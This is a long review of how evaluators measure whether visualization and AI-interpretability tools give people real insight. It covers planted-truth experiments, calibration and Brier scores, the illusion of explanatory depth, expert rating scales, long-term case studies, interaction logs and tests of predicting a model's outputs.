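*Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues, 2023) tested an idea close to what Hullman and Gelman recommend. In two online experiments, participants judged relationships such as the one between programmers' income and their free time. Before seeing any data, some participants set the slope of a line on an empty chart to show the relationship they expected, and moved a slider to show how uncertain they were. The chart displayed random points that fit this belief, refreshed five times a second, so that participants could see what their belief implied.

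Participants then saw a scatterplot. Some scatterplots reflected the true relationship the researchers had built in, while others were misleading samples that suggested a relationship where there was none or hid a real one. Participants described the true relationship in their own words, and the researchers marked the answers. People who had stated a belief before seeing the data made 21 percent more correct inferences and 12 percent fewer false discoveries than people who stated one only afterward.

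In the second experiment, Koonchanok and colleagues added displays that highlighted either the uncertainty in the sample or how well the data matched the participant's belief. Neither type of display gave a significant further benefit.

The choice of questions probably helped this remedy. Koonchanok and colleagues based them on common knowledge and recruited 40 people to find out what most people believe about each one. Prior beliefs that are roughly right help people reject a misleading chart. But when the truth is surprising, relying on prior beliefs could lead someone to dismiss a real discovery, and finding surprising truths is a large part of what exploratory tools are for. Koonchanok and colleagues recognize the risk that people will cling to their prior beliefs. A test with planted relationships that contradict common beliefs would show how serious that risk is.

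### Rewarding good decisions

Sarma and colleagues object that neither Zgraggen's study nor Battle and Heer's gave participants a reason to be careful. If a true finding is worth a great deal and a false one carries little penalty, reporting many false findings is sensible. They therefore set a penalty for each kind of error.

Their 180 online participants played a manager who has to decide which sales regions are profitable. Each region had 200 stores, but participants saw the profits of only 20. They judged 12, 16 or 20 regions at a time, over 30 rounds, and about 70 percent of the regions were not profitable on average. The points worked as follows:

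| | Region is profitable | Region is not profitable |
|---|---|---|
| Participant marks it as profitable | +50 | −150 |
| Participant marks it as not profitable | −40 | +10 |

Marking a region as profitable earns 90 points more than not doing so if the region is profitable, and 160 points less if it is not. Marking it therefore raises the expected score only if the chance that the region is profitable exceeds 160/250, or 64 percent. Sarma and colleagues set the points to encourage people to keep their false discovery rate at or below 25 percent.

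A third of the participants saw the 20 stores as plain dots. Another third saw the average with a 50 percent confidence interval, a bar showing a range of plausible values for the true average. The rest saw a curve showing how plausible each value was. Sarma and colleagues compared all three groups with two automatic strategies, one that tested each region separately and one that used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

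People who saw dots wrongly marked unprofitable regions more often than the separate tests did. Those who saw intervals or curves did so less often than the separate tests, though more often than Benjamini-Hochberg. These errors made up 14 to 15 percent of all decisions with intervals and 10 to 13 percent with curves. All three groups exceeded the target false discovery rate of 25 percent. Participants did not become noticeably stricter when they had more regions to judge, although a proper correction would require it.

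Sarma and colleagues conclude that people who can see the uncertainty may partly correct for multiple comparisons. But a participant could beat the separate tests through general caution, without making any allowance for the number of comparisons. The separate tests lost 7,650 points over the 480 decisions. With 30 percent of regions profitable, someone who never marked a region as profitable would have lost only about 2,400 points.

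The comparison between displays is stronger evidence, since all three groups had the same incentives and made the same kind of decisions. Showing uncertainty directly seems to protect people better than leaving them to judge it from dots. It is less certain that this would help as much in free exploration, because Sarma and colleagues chose the question and put every relevant chart on the screen.

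### Shared datasets and hidden stories

*Promoting Insight-Based Evaluation of Visualizations* (Plaisant, Fekete and Grinstein, 2008) describes three contests, held from 2003 to 2005, in which teams explored data and reported their insights. The organizers archived the materials for others to use as benchmarks. Evaluators can use shared data to compare what different tools reveal, but they also need an answer key to mark the insights right or wrong.

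Experimenters can know the true findings in advance by planting a story in the data. Kwon and colleagues, for example, had students search fictional reports for a terrorist plot. Finding a plot requires people to connect clues from several documents, which is closer to real investigative work than spotting a correlation. But the students knew there was a plot to find, whereas people exploring real data may be looking at only noise.

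The two kinds of study also measure different failures, since Kwon and colleagues measured how much of the truth people found, while Zgraggen and colleagues measured how much of what people reported was true. Either measure can mislead on its own. Suppose a dataset contains ten planted facts. One person reports four findings, all true, and another reports 20, of which eight are true and each match a different planted fact. The second person found 80 percent of the planted facts and the first found 40 percent, but 60 percent of the second person's findings are false. The second list might be more useful to a detective who can check every lead, while the first would be safer for a hospital about to change its procedures.

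## What users report about their own understanding

Many evaluators ask people whether a tool helped them, because a questionnaire takes minutes and suits any tool, while planting facts in a dataset takes work. The answers can disagree with measured insight. In the 2005 gene study, Spotfire users' estimates of their insight exceeded the insights they reported, and in the LITE study, the layout that people rated highest for understanding the large graph had the lowest insight score.

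Questionnaires often conflate liking a tool, finding it easy to use, feeling that one understands, and actually understanding. Someone reading an attribution graph might enjoy using the browser, find the features they want in seconds and feel sure how the model reached its answer, yet wrongly predict what happens when a researcher suppresses one of those features. Users can reliably report whether they like a tool and whether they feel they understand, but a test is needed to find out whether they do.

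*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes cases where people's perceived and actual understanding did not change together. In one, explanations that showed a model's inner workings improved people's actual understanding but had no significant effect on how well they felt they understood.

The opposite can happen when an explanation leaves something out. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) separately tested whether people understood what an explanation stated and what it left unspecified. People found explanations easiest when they understood the stated part but not the unspecified part. For example, a chart might rank income as the most important factor in a loan decision without showing whether a higher income always helps. A reader who doesn't notice the omission may find the chart simpler than a reader who does. Attribution graphs similarly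 don't show why attention moved information from one word to another.

An explanation can also be wrong about the system. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) draws on a distinction between plausible explanations, which seem right to users, and faithful ones, which reflect the model's actual reasoning. Users can fully understand a plausible but unfaithful explanation and still misunderstand the model.

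### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to think they can explain how things work in more detail than they can, which Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called the illusion of explanatory depth. Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe the procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants first learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a can opener or a zipper, then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. Next, they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. In the usual version, people re-rate each item right after trying to explain it.

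Ratings fell by about half a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* of 0.49, based on two of the original studies). Ratings fell little or not at all for facts such as national capitals, procedures such as cooking pasta, and stories such as movie plots, so general overconfidence does not explain the result. One proposed cause is that people who can name the parts of a system assume they know how the parts work together. A reader who has named every supernode in an attribution graph could make the same mistake.

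Later studies have replicated the basic finding. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total. *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* reports the same fall for political policies, with a much larger sample than earlier studies used.

It is less clear what the fall means. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, had people rate their understanding of six things, explain one of them and then re-rate all six. In the second and third experiments, some people copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The average ratings before and after were:

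| Experiment | The item they explained | The items they did not explain | People who copied text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: six devices | 3.99 → 3.60 | 3.99 → 3.45 | No such group |
| 2: the same devices | 3.47 → 3.11 | 3.47 → 3.03 | 3.56 → 3.37 |
| 3: devices, nature and politics | 4.07 → 3.86 | 4.01 → 3.59 | 4.10 → 3.95 |

People who struggled to explain a zipper also lowered their ratings of how well they understood helicopters. They can't have discovered gaps in their knowledge of helicopters by writing about zippers, so Meyers and colleagues suggest that a feeling of ignorance spreads from one topic to others. Some of the fall seems to come from being asked twice. Among people who copied text, ratings fell by 0.19 in the second experiment and 0.15 in the third, compared with 0.36 and 0.21 for the item people had explained. An evaluator who uses a second rating to expose overconfidence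 therefore needs a comparison group that rates its understanding twice without explaining anything.

Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* discusses another possible cause, regression to the mean, in which extreme ratings move towards the average when people repeat them. This would raise low ratings as well as lower high ones, so it could lower the overall average only if the experimenter had picked items that people rated unusually highly at first.

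The wording of the question may matter more. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can mean "How do I use it?" Someone who can use a zipper might sensibly give a high rating, then lower it on learning that the experimenter meant the mechanism. From their second experiment on, Meyers and colleagues told people to rate their ability to explain every step. Ratings still fell, so misreading the question can't fully account for the drop. But the first ratings for the same six devices were about half a point lower than in the first experiment, a bigger difference than explaining a device made. Different people took part, so this comparison is loose, but it suggests that a precise question removes some overestimation before people try to explain anything.

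Knowing that somebody else understands something can also raise people's ratings of their own understanding. In experiments from *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, people rated their understanding of an unfamiliar natural phenomenon more highly when they heard that scientists understood it, even though they received no explanation. This happened only when the scientists' explanation seemed available to them.

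### Explanations of AI decisions

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion among people using explanations of a model that predicts loan defaults. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with the model's predicted risk for each. Cells were shaded red for facts that raised the predicted risk and blue for facts that lowered it. The shading showed each fact's Shapley value, which is its share of the difference between the borrower's predicted risk and a baseline of 32 percent. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points.

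Participants could load more requests or invent a borrower and see the prediction. Forty people took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 online without one. They rated their understanding on a scale from 1 (can name the facts the model uses) to 7 (knows the effect of each value and how the values interact).

| When people rated their understanding | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
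| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing how the model works in writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Six of the test questions asked which of five ranges the model would predict for a new borrower. The other two asked which of three borrowers the model rated most or least risky. Guessing would get 1.86 of the eight questions right on average. People with a moderator averaged 2.85, and people online averaged 2.66. Both groups had learned something, since their wrong answers were also closer to the correct ones than guesses would have been, but they got only about a third of the questions right.

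Writing an explanation lowered ratings in the moderated group but had no significant effect online, where people spent less time on it (6.7 minutes on average, compared with 10.9). Online ratings fell only after people saw their results. Asking users to explain themselves may therefore do little to correct overconfidence in people working quickly.

Chromik and colleagues did not test anyone before showing the explanations, so it is unclear whether the rise from 4.33 to 4.75 reflected real learning. They also had no group that only repeated the ratings. However, repetition is unlikely to explain the final fall in the online ratings, which had stayed almost level over the previous two stages. Disappointment is a more plausible alternative, because people who have just learned that they failed most of a test may rate themselves too low. It is hard to tell whether they did, since a rating of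 4.6 does not correspond to a particular test score.

Expertise does not seem to prevent the problem. Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied data scientists and machine-learning engineers in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). Chromik and colleagues report that these experts took the charts from interpretability tools at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems in the data or the model.

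Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* that people's preferences and trust did not predict how well they performed. They also warned against using proxy tasks, such as guessing what an AI will predict, in place of the decisions the AI is supposed to help with. The test that Chromik and colleagues used is a proxy task in this sense, because it measured how well people could predict the model rather than how wisely they would lend money.

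More recent work tries to reduce the illusion. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) treats it as the key bias behind misread explanations. The paper proposes complementary explanations, and the first step is to identify what an explanation states and what it leaves unspecified. It also warns that exploring a model interactively gives people more information but does not guarantee understanding, which applies to any graph browser.

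The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the illusion of understanding will grow as AI makes answers easier to get, because people may mistake access to an explanation for understanding it. Researchers could test this prediction by comparing people who name the supernodes in a graph themselves with people who receive names written by a language model.

### Calibration

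A rating of 5 out of 7 can't be right or wrong, but a statement such as "I'm 80 percent sure of this answer" can be compared with results. *Calibration* is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If someone is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the answers they are 80 percent sure of will be correct. The simplest summary is

overconfidence = mean confidence − share of answers that are right

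The Brier score uses the confidence in each answer:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ(*p* − *o*)²

*N* is the number of answers, *p* is the stated probability that an answer is right, and *o* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

In a hypothetical example, a person answers ten questions about a dataset using an old version of a tool, then ten equally difficult questions using a new version with more charts. For simplicity, she gets the same six question numbers right both times.

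| Question | Answer | Confidence, old version | Squared error | Confidence, new version | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 70% | 0.09 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 2 | Right | 60% | 0.16 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 3 | Wrong | 60% | 0.36 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 4 | Right | 80% | 0.04 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 5 | Wrong | 50% | 0.25 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 6 | Right | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 7 | Right | 50% | 0.25 | 70% | 0.09 |
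| 8 | Wrong | 50% | 0.25 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 9 | Right | 70% | 0.09 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 10 | Wrong | 50% | 0.25 | 70% | 0.49 |
| **Average** | **60% right** | **60%** | **0.19** | **82%** | **0.26** |

Her accuracy is 60 percent both times, but her overconfidence rises from 0 to 22 percentage points. Her Brier score also becomes slightly worse than if she had said 50 percent every time. An evaluator who asked only how sure she felt would conclude that the new version had helped.

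Each measure can mislead on its own. Suppose she had been 50 percent sure of her six right answers and 75 percent sure of her four wrong ones. Her mean confidence would be 60 percent and her overconfidence zero, although she trusted her wrong answers more than her right ones. Her Brier score of 0.375 would reveal the problem. But someone who is completely sure of ten answers and gets nine right has an excellent Brier score of 0.10 despite being overconfident by 10 points. Evaluators should therefore report accuracy, overconfidence and the Brier score together.

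They also need many answers from each person. With ten questions and a true accuracy of 60 percent, the share of right answers has a standard error of about 15 points, so one person's 22-point gap could easily be due to chance.

Chromik and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale. The online group was more confident than the moderated group and made larger errors, which suggests worse calibration. But a rating of "confident" doesn't correspond to any particular percentage, so we can't tell how overconfident either group was. The seven-point confidence ratings that Oh and colleagues collected have the same limitation.

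### Expert ratings of a tool's value

The strongest argument for ratings is that they can cover benefits that are hard to test. Stasko proposed judging a visualization by its value, *V* = *T* + *I* + *E* + *C*, where the terms stand for its ability to:

- ***T*:** minimize the time needed to answer a wide variety of questions
- ***I*:** prompt insights and insightful questions
- ***E*:** convey the essence of the data as a whole
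- ***C*:** generate confidence, knowledge and trust about the data and its context

Stasko's example is a stock-market map that shows each company as a rectangle, green if its price has risen and red if it has fallen. On September 29, 2008, when the market fell by 777 points, the map was almost entirely bright red, with one small green cell for a gold stock. A viewer could see at a glance how the market as a whole had done, but questions about the prices of single companies would not measure that benefit.

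Stasko offers the equation as a description, gives its terms no units, and includes no term for error. In the ten-question example, the new version of the tool could gain value through *C* because it made the user more confident, even though she was right no more often. Stasko mentions knowledge alongside confidence, so he presumably means justified confidence, but an evaluator would still have to check whether the user's confidence was justified.

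In *A Heuristic Approach to Value-Driven Evaluation of Visualizations*, Wall, Agnihotri and colleagues (2018) turned the equation into a questionnaire called ICE-T, short for insight, confidence, essence and time. People who know visualization design try a tool and rate 21 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One statement about insight is that the visualization "helps generate data-driven questions". The confidence statements are mostly about the design, such as whether it avoids misleading displays and would reveal missing data. Experts therefore judge whether users would have good reason to be confident, which is better than measuring how confident users feel.

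The statements are grouped into ten guidelines, and the guidelines into the four components. The evaluator averages the ratings at each level, so the single statement about revealing problems in the data makes up a twelfth of the total score, while some insight statements make up a thirty-sixth each. Wall and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance and suggest that evaluators could choose other weights.

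ICE-T takes little effort to use because it needs no answer key and no transcripts to code. Wall and colleagues estimate that five raters are enough. In their trial, 15 experts, all with doctorates, each rated three interactive visualizations of data on US colleges that students had made for a course. Visualization B, a scatterplot with extensive filters, averaged 5.30, compared with 4.67 for A and 3.96 for C. Eleven experts scored B highest and eleven scored C lowest. This ranking matched the course instructors' assessment and the researchers' prediction.

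On average, an expert's ratings of the statements correlated with the group's at 0.68 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.54 for C. This is good evidence that experts interpret the statements in similar ways and can tell a strong student project from a weak one. But Wall and colleagues deliberately chose projects of different quality, so the trial doesn't show whether ICE-T can distinguish between two good tools.

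Although the experts agreed on the ranking, they also differed widely in how generously they scored. The five most generous raters gave B an average of 5.8, while the five strictest gave it 4.4. Wall and colleagues suggest that a good visualization should score at least 5, so B would pass with the first group and fail with the second. These groups are the extremes, but the gap between them shows that comparing tools rated by the same people is safer than holding a single tool to a fixed standard. Four of the experts said that rating a small set of visualizations relative to each other might work better.

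The trial did not measure whether anyone learned more about colleges from B. The experts could have agreed because they share ideas about good design, and the instructors' grades are expert opinion too. Wall and colleagues say the match with the grades is "not a formal validation", and suggest checking whether ICE-T's insight scores correlate with the results of an insight-based evaluation. The 2005 gene study suggests the two may not always correlate. GeneSpring's many features might well have earned it high ratings from experts, but its users were slow to reach any insight.

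## Long-term field studies and interaction logs

GeneSpring might have done better in the 2005 gene study if its users had had more time. Some gave up, but a biologist whose laboratory had paid for the program would probably have kept going or asked a colleague for help. In a two-hour session, an evaluator can't tell a poor tool from one that takes longer to learn. The session also ends before anyone can run a follow-up experiment or come back to a puzzling chart a week later. Major discoveries are rare, so an evaluator who watches for one afternoon will almost certainly miss them.

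Most evaluations have been short. In *Integrating Statistics and Visualization*, Perer and Shneiderman (2008) reviewed 132 papers from visualization conferences between 2005 and 2007. Only 39 included a user evaluation, and participants in all 39 used the tool for less than two hours. Thirty of the 39 gave standard tasks to people who were new to the subject.

### Following analysts through their own projects

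Saraiya, North and colleagues (2006), in *An Insight-Based Longitudinal Study of Visual Analytics*, tried to capture the whole process of getting from raw data to the insights an analyst wants. They followed biologists and bioinformaticians analyzing real microarray data for months. Unlike the volunteers in the 2005 study, these participants had a stake in the results. *Examining the Use of a Visual Analytics System for Sensemaking Tasks* (Kang and Stasko, 2012) reports that the participants kept diaries of their analysis, their insights, the charts and interactions that led to them, and their successes and frustrations with the software.

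The diaries can show how an analyst puts an insight together over weeks and which tools contributed to it, whereas the 2005 study treated an insight as a timestamped remark. The diary study therefore described how analysts work, instead of ranking tools. The description was meant to guide designers and make later evaluations more realistic. Diaries depend on what analysts choose to record, though, and many researchers are reluctant to write down their experiences.

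Shneiderman and Plaisant (2006), in *Strategies for Evaluating Information Visualization Tools*, suggest an attractive log book as a partial remedy. The log book is part of a method they call multi-dimensional in-depth long-term case studies, or MILCs. "Multi-dimensional" means combining observation, interviews, surveys and automatic logs. "In-depth" means the researcher works closely enough with the expert to become a partner or assistant.

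They suggest starting with three to five experts and studying them for several weeks or months. Before the study begins, the researcher documents the experts' current tools and settles what would count as professional success, such as submitting a paper. The researcher then trains the experts, visits them regularly and changes the software when they need something it lacks. The experts should keep using whichever tool suits each task best, so that they don't use the new one just to please the researcher.

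An early study of this kind looked at HCE, one of the five tools in the 2005 gene study. Five experts each worked with a researcher for about an hour a week, for up to six weeks, though two dropped out. Shneiderman and Plaisant report that the other three, a biologist, a statistician and a meteorologist, all made important scientific discoveries, including a strong association between a gene and body composition. HCE's developers were on call for these experts and could point out options such as the column-reordering switch that users in the 2005 study had missed.

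### Four people and their networks

Perer and Shneiderman applied the method to SocialAction, their program for exploring social networks. It draws the network as a graph and lets users rank, color and hide nodes or edges according to statistics. Each of the four participants had an hour-long interview about their goals and two hours of training, then used the program on their own data. For the first two to four weeks, the developers added features on request. For the next two to four weeks, they observed without changing the software. In a final interview, participants rated how far they had achieved each goal.

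Chris Wilson, a magazine editor, wanted to find alliances in the US Senate and had already tried three other programs without finding an interesting pattern. In his network, an edge joined two senators who had voted the same way in the first half of 2007, and its strength was the number of times they had done so. The graph was tangled because nearly everyone votes for uncontroversial resolutions, which connected every senator to every other.

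SocialAction let Wilson hide the weaker edges. When he kept only pairs with at least 180 shared votes, the two parties separated, and he could see which four Republicans were most likely to vote with Democrats. At a threshold of 290 votes, the Democrats were still much more tightly connected than the Republicans. Wilson read this as evidence of how well the Democratic leadership kept its members in line.

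The other participants also gained useful insights. Jimmy Lin, who studied the "related articles" links on the medical search engine PubMed, found groups of relevant papers that readers could never reach by following the links, and submitted a paper on the results. James Hendrickson, a criminology student, saw that different people were central to a terrorist network depending on whether the edges stood for friendship or religious ties.

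Bruce Hoppe, a consultant, used SocialAction to study hospital boards for a health insurer. One trustee with only four connections was the most important go-between in the network. The insurer's staff then questioned the graph and discovered gaps in their own data, so Hoppe had to stop until they had corrected it. He said he was more likely to recommend SocialAction to clients than to adopt it as his own main tool.

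### Why the tool rarely gets clear credit

Perer and Shneiderman conclude that tightly integrating statistics with visualization improves exploratory analysis. In their case studies, four people using a program with this integration reached findings they valued. Showing an improvement would have required comparing them with similar analysts who had the same training and weekly conversations but used a program without the integration.

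Wilson's failures with other programs are the nearest thing to a comparison. But he had already put a lot of effort into the data before he opened SocialAction, and he then got weeks of support from network researchers. He might have seen the same split between the parties in one of the other programs if someone had told him to delete the weak edges first. Hoppe's trustee had the highest score in the network for betweenness (how often a person lies on the shortest paths between others), so a table sorted by that score would have put her at the top, though the scatterplot did make it obvious how few connections she had.

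All four participants had also sought out SocialAction themselves. Kang and Stasko chose people in a similar way when they studied Jigsaw, a program that shows which people, places and organizations appear together in documents. About 150 people had downloaded it, and Kang and Stasko interviewed six who had emailed them questions and so were known to be using it. The six had used Jigsaw for two to 14 months and found it helpful in various ways, but choosing participants this way excluded anyone who had tried it briefly and then deleted it.

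Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes. People looking back over a year are likely to remember a successful case better than the sessions that produced nothing. One of the six interviewees, a fraud investigator in Malaysia, described a case with about 100,000 fictitious supplier invoices. His team had found the invoices with different software and already had a suspect when they opened Jigsaw. They loaded the suspect's emails into it and found a motive, the cost of educating his children overseas.

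Shneiderman and Plaisant concede that success will often be hard to trace to a tool, since new results from colleagues or a change in management can matter as much. They expect some reassurance when interviews, observations and logs all show that people use a feature often. That would show that people rely on the feature, but they might still have made the discovery without it.

*Using MILC Studies for Evaluation*, a guide from HCIL, a laboratory in Maryland, recommends that researchers also report failed cases and what got in the way. It also describes a "chauffeur mode", in which a researcher operates the program for the analyst. This means developers don't have to fix every usability problem first, but it makes it even harder to tell who or what produced an insight.

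Researchers could get a partial comparison by giving analysts the tool in random order, about a month apart, and recording how often those still waiting make discoveries without it. Because discoveries are rare, such a study would need far more than five analysts. Shneiderman and Plaisant recommend a staggered start, though only to fix problems with training. They also envision projects with hundreds of users and three to ten researchers, lasting one to three years.

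### Matching actions to insights

An interaction log records what a user does in a program, such as selecting, filtering or opening an item, and the time of each action. Software can collect logs from any number of people at almost no cost. If certain actions reliably led to good insights, an evaluator could estimate insight from the log and skip most of the interviews and coding.

Guo and colleagues (2016) looked for links between interaction and insight by giving people open-ended tasks and comparing their logs with transcripts of what they said. *Characterizing the Quality of Insight by Interactions* summarizes the results as showing that people who explored more new items reported more facts, while people who filtered more reported fewer. These are correlations, so filtering may not be why people reported fewer facts. Someone with one narrow question will filter heavily and report one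 fact, and would not necessarily report more without the filters.

A 2020 study tried to predict the quality of insights instead of their number. Fourteen researchers from a cancer institute used MediSyn, a program that shows which drugs work against which mutations in which tumors. They typed in a task, explored, and aimed to write at least five notes on what they found. The software logged each action, when it happened, and which drugs, mutations or tumors it involved. It counted hovering over an item only if the hover lasted three seconds.

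The participants wrote 86 notes. The researchers discarded 27, nearly all of them requests for missing data, and treated the other 59 as insights. They divided the logs into 37 trails, each running from the selection of a new set of items to the last note about it. They found seven recurring patterns in the trails. In "drill-down", for example, a person selects items from a list and then opens details of how they are related. In "sampling", the person adds a related item from the display or from someone's note, and then opens details.

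Two of the researchers graded every insight from 1 to 5 on several qualities. For each participant, they averaged the grades and calculated how much of the activity each pattern or action made up. They compared the average grades with these proportions mostly using Kendall's tau, which is the share of all participant pairs ranked in the same order on both measures minus the share ranked in opposite orders, adjusted for ties. With no ties, a tau of 0.37 would mean that 68 percent of pairs were in the same order on both measures, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

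| In the log | Quality of the insights | Tau | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Unexpectedness | 0.49 | 0.024 |
| Sampling | Depth | 0.46 | 0.033 |
| Adding related items | Unexpectedness | 0.38 | 0.064 |
| Drill-down | Domain value | 0.37 | 0.081 |
| Number of actions | Domain value | 0.26 | 0.207 |

The researchers tested so many combinations that a p-value had to fall below 0.003 to count as significant, and none did. The grades were also noisy. Before discussion, the tau between the two graders was 0.42 for both unexpectedness and depth but only 0.25 for domain value, which evaluators would most want to predict.

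The depth and domain value scales also conflict. A note about one specific drug and mutation counted as deep, but a simple observation of one such relation got a low domain value. Deeper insights therefore tended to have lower domain value, so a designer who encouraged sampling to increase depth might be encouraging minor observations.

The researchers also compared the three participants whose insights had the highest domain value with the three whose insights had the lowest. All three high scorers had used drill-down, seven times in total, while only one low scorer had, twice. The researchers see this as some confirmation of the correlation, but it isn't independent evidence, because these six people were already included in the correlation. The high scorers also spent nearly twice as long on each insight and drew more on what they already knew about cancer. Perhaps people who know a subject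 well both look up more details and write better notes, in which case teaching novices to drill down would achieve little. The study is a reasonable source of hypotheses for a larger one, but the correlations it found are too weak to replace expert scoring.

### Entropy as a measure that ignores content

Holman wanted a measure that would work for any subject, because it would not depend on what the data was about. The idea was that people who understand a collection of documents will sort it into more orderly groups, and that a program can measure the order with Shannon entropy:

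H = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

Here *p* is the fraction of the words in a group that are a particular word, and the sum runs over every different word. Suppose a folder holds two documents, one containing just the word "Boston" and the other just the word "Amsterdam". Each word makes up half the total, so the entropy is 1 bit. If someone moves the documents into separate folders, the entropy of each folder is 0. The program calculates this from word counts alone, without any information about what the words mean.

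Holman asked 12 students to sort 20 fictional intelligence reports into four folders and explain the terrorist plots. They had 15 minutes, then another 10 to refine their groups. Their explanations scored an average of 2.3 points out of 20 after the first period and 8.25 after the second. The students' groups had about 2 percent less entropy than random groups of the same sizes when entropy was calculated from every word, and 6 percent less when it was calculated from only the names of people, places and organizations.

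Students with higher scores tended to produce groups with lower entropy, but the sample was too small for a meaningful statistical test. Part of the link comes from the scoring, because students earned points for grouping reports on the same plot, which also lowers entropy. Some students with very low scores also produced groups with unusually low entropy. Sorting the reports by month, for example, would be orderly and correct but could reveal nothing about a plot.

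The students also rated their confidence in each move as high or low, but these ratings did not correspond to their scores. Holman suggests the students were judging how well a report fitted their own scheme. A student could put 15 reports in one folder with high confidence because they all came from the FBI.

### What a log leaves open

Logs are most useful for showing what people did not look at. Ten of the 14 cancer researchers opened details before reaching an insight, but only one went on to the publication behind the data, an omission few people would mention in an interview.

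Logs provide much less evidence of how people interpreted what they saw. A pointer that rests on a node for three seconds could mean careful reading, confusion or distraction. In the Dallas graph, if a reader never opens the Texas features but reports that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, the log suggests that the reader relied on knowledge of geography rather than the graph. If the reader does open them, the log is the same whether they recognized Texas or thought the features were about cattle.

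Recorded speech can settle some of these cases. If a user looks at a node for a long time and then says "so that's Texas," the remark counts as an insight, whereas "what is this?" is a question. Someone still has to check whether the feature does represent Texas. The 2026 study of a tutoring program matched the two records by grouping students' speech by their logged actions, which is one way to do it, and automatic coding makes this less work for large numbers of people.

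## Tests of whether interpretability tools help people understand AI models

A reader can draw a false conclusion from an accurate attribution graph, for example by mistaking the Texas features in the Dallas graph for features about cattle. Conversely, a reader who knows that Dallas is in Texas would probably guess the middle step correctly even if the graph showed it incorrectly. An evaluator therefore has to test separately whether the graph is faithful to the model's computation and whether the reader forms true beliefs about the model.

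Intervention tests address the graph's faithfulness to the model. If suppressing the Texas features makes "Austin" less likely, this supports the graph whether or not a reader understands it. To test understanding, the evaluator could ask readers to predict the intervention's result before seeing it. *ADAG* makes a similar distinction, noting that after researchers find and verify the part of a model responsible for a behavior, they still have much to do to make it legible to people.

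### Predicting what a model will do

In a prediction test, people predict a model's output with and without an explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two types. In forward simulation, a person predicts the output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the model's output for a changed version of that input.

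Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both types with 32 undergraduates and two small neural networks. One network judged whether movie reviews were positive, and the other judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The forward test had four stages:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions but no explanations.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
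3. They studied the original 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

The model was wrong on half of the test inputs, so participants couldn't do well just by working out the right answer. A test based on the Dallas prompt would need the same precaution. If the model always named the correct capital, people who knew the capitals would get full marks without looking at a graph.

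Hase and Bansal compared four kinds of explanation and a combination of all four. LIME lists the words or facts that raised or lowered a prediction, with a weight for each. Anchor gives a rule that nearly guarantees the prediction. The prototype method shows a similar known case, and the decision-boundary method shows a series of small edits that would reverse the prediction.

Before seeing explanations, participants predicted the model's output correctly 63 percent of the time for reviews and 71 percent for incomes. LIME raised accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points, and the prototype method raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by 10 points. No other improvement was statistically significant. These two are also doubtful, because Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, and neither improvement remains significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction within its own group of ten. They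 also caution that their estimates were imprecise and that some of the other methods may help too.

Participants' ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to how much the explanations helped them predict the model. Participants rated how well each explanation showed "why the system thought what it did" on a scale from 1 to 7. For incomes, the combined explanations had the second-highest average rating, 5.1, but improved accuracy by only 0.3 points. On the counterfactual tests, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people who rated an explanation more highly were more likely to predict the model correctly. For reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

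One of their examples shows how an explanation can be accurate but of little help. The model classified a review as positive, and Anchor's rule for that judgment was the presence of the word "bittersweet". Participants then had to predict the model's judgment of an altered review that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary". The rule covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so they had to guess. An attribution graph has a similar limit because it covers only one prompt.

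### Predicting what activates part of an image model

Other researchers have tested whether people can predict the activity of single units inside a model. This task is closer to reading an attribution graph, where people have to work out what each feature represents.

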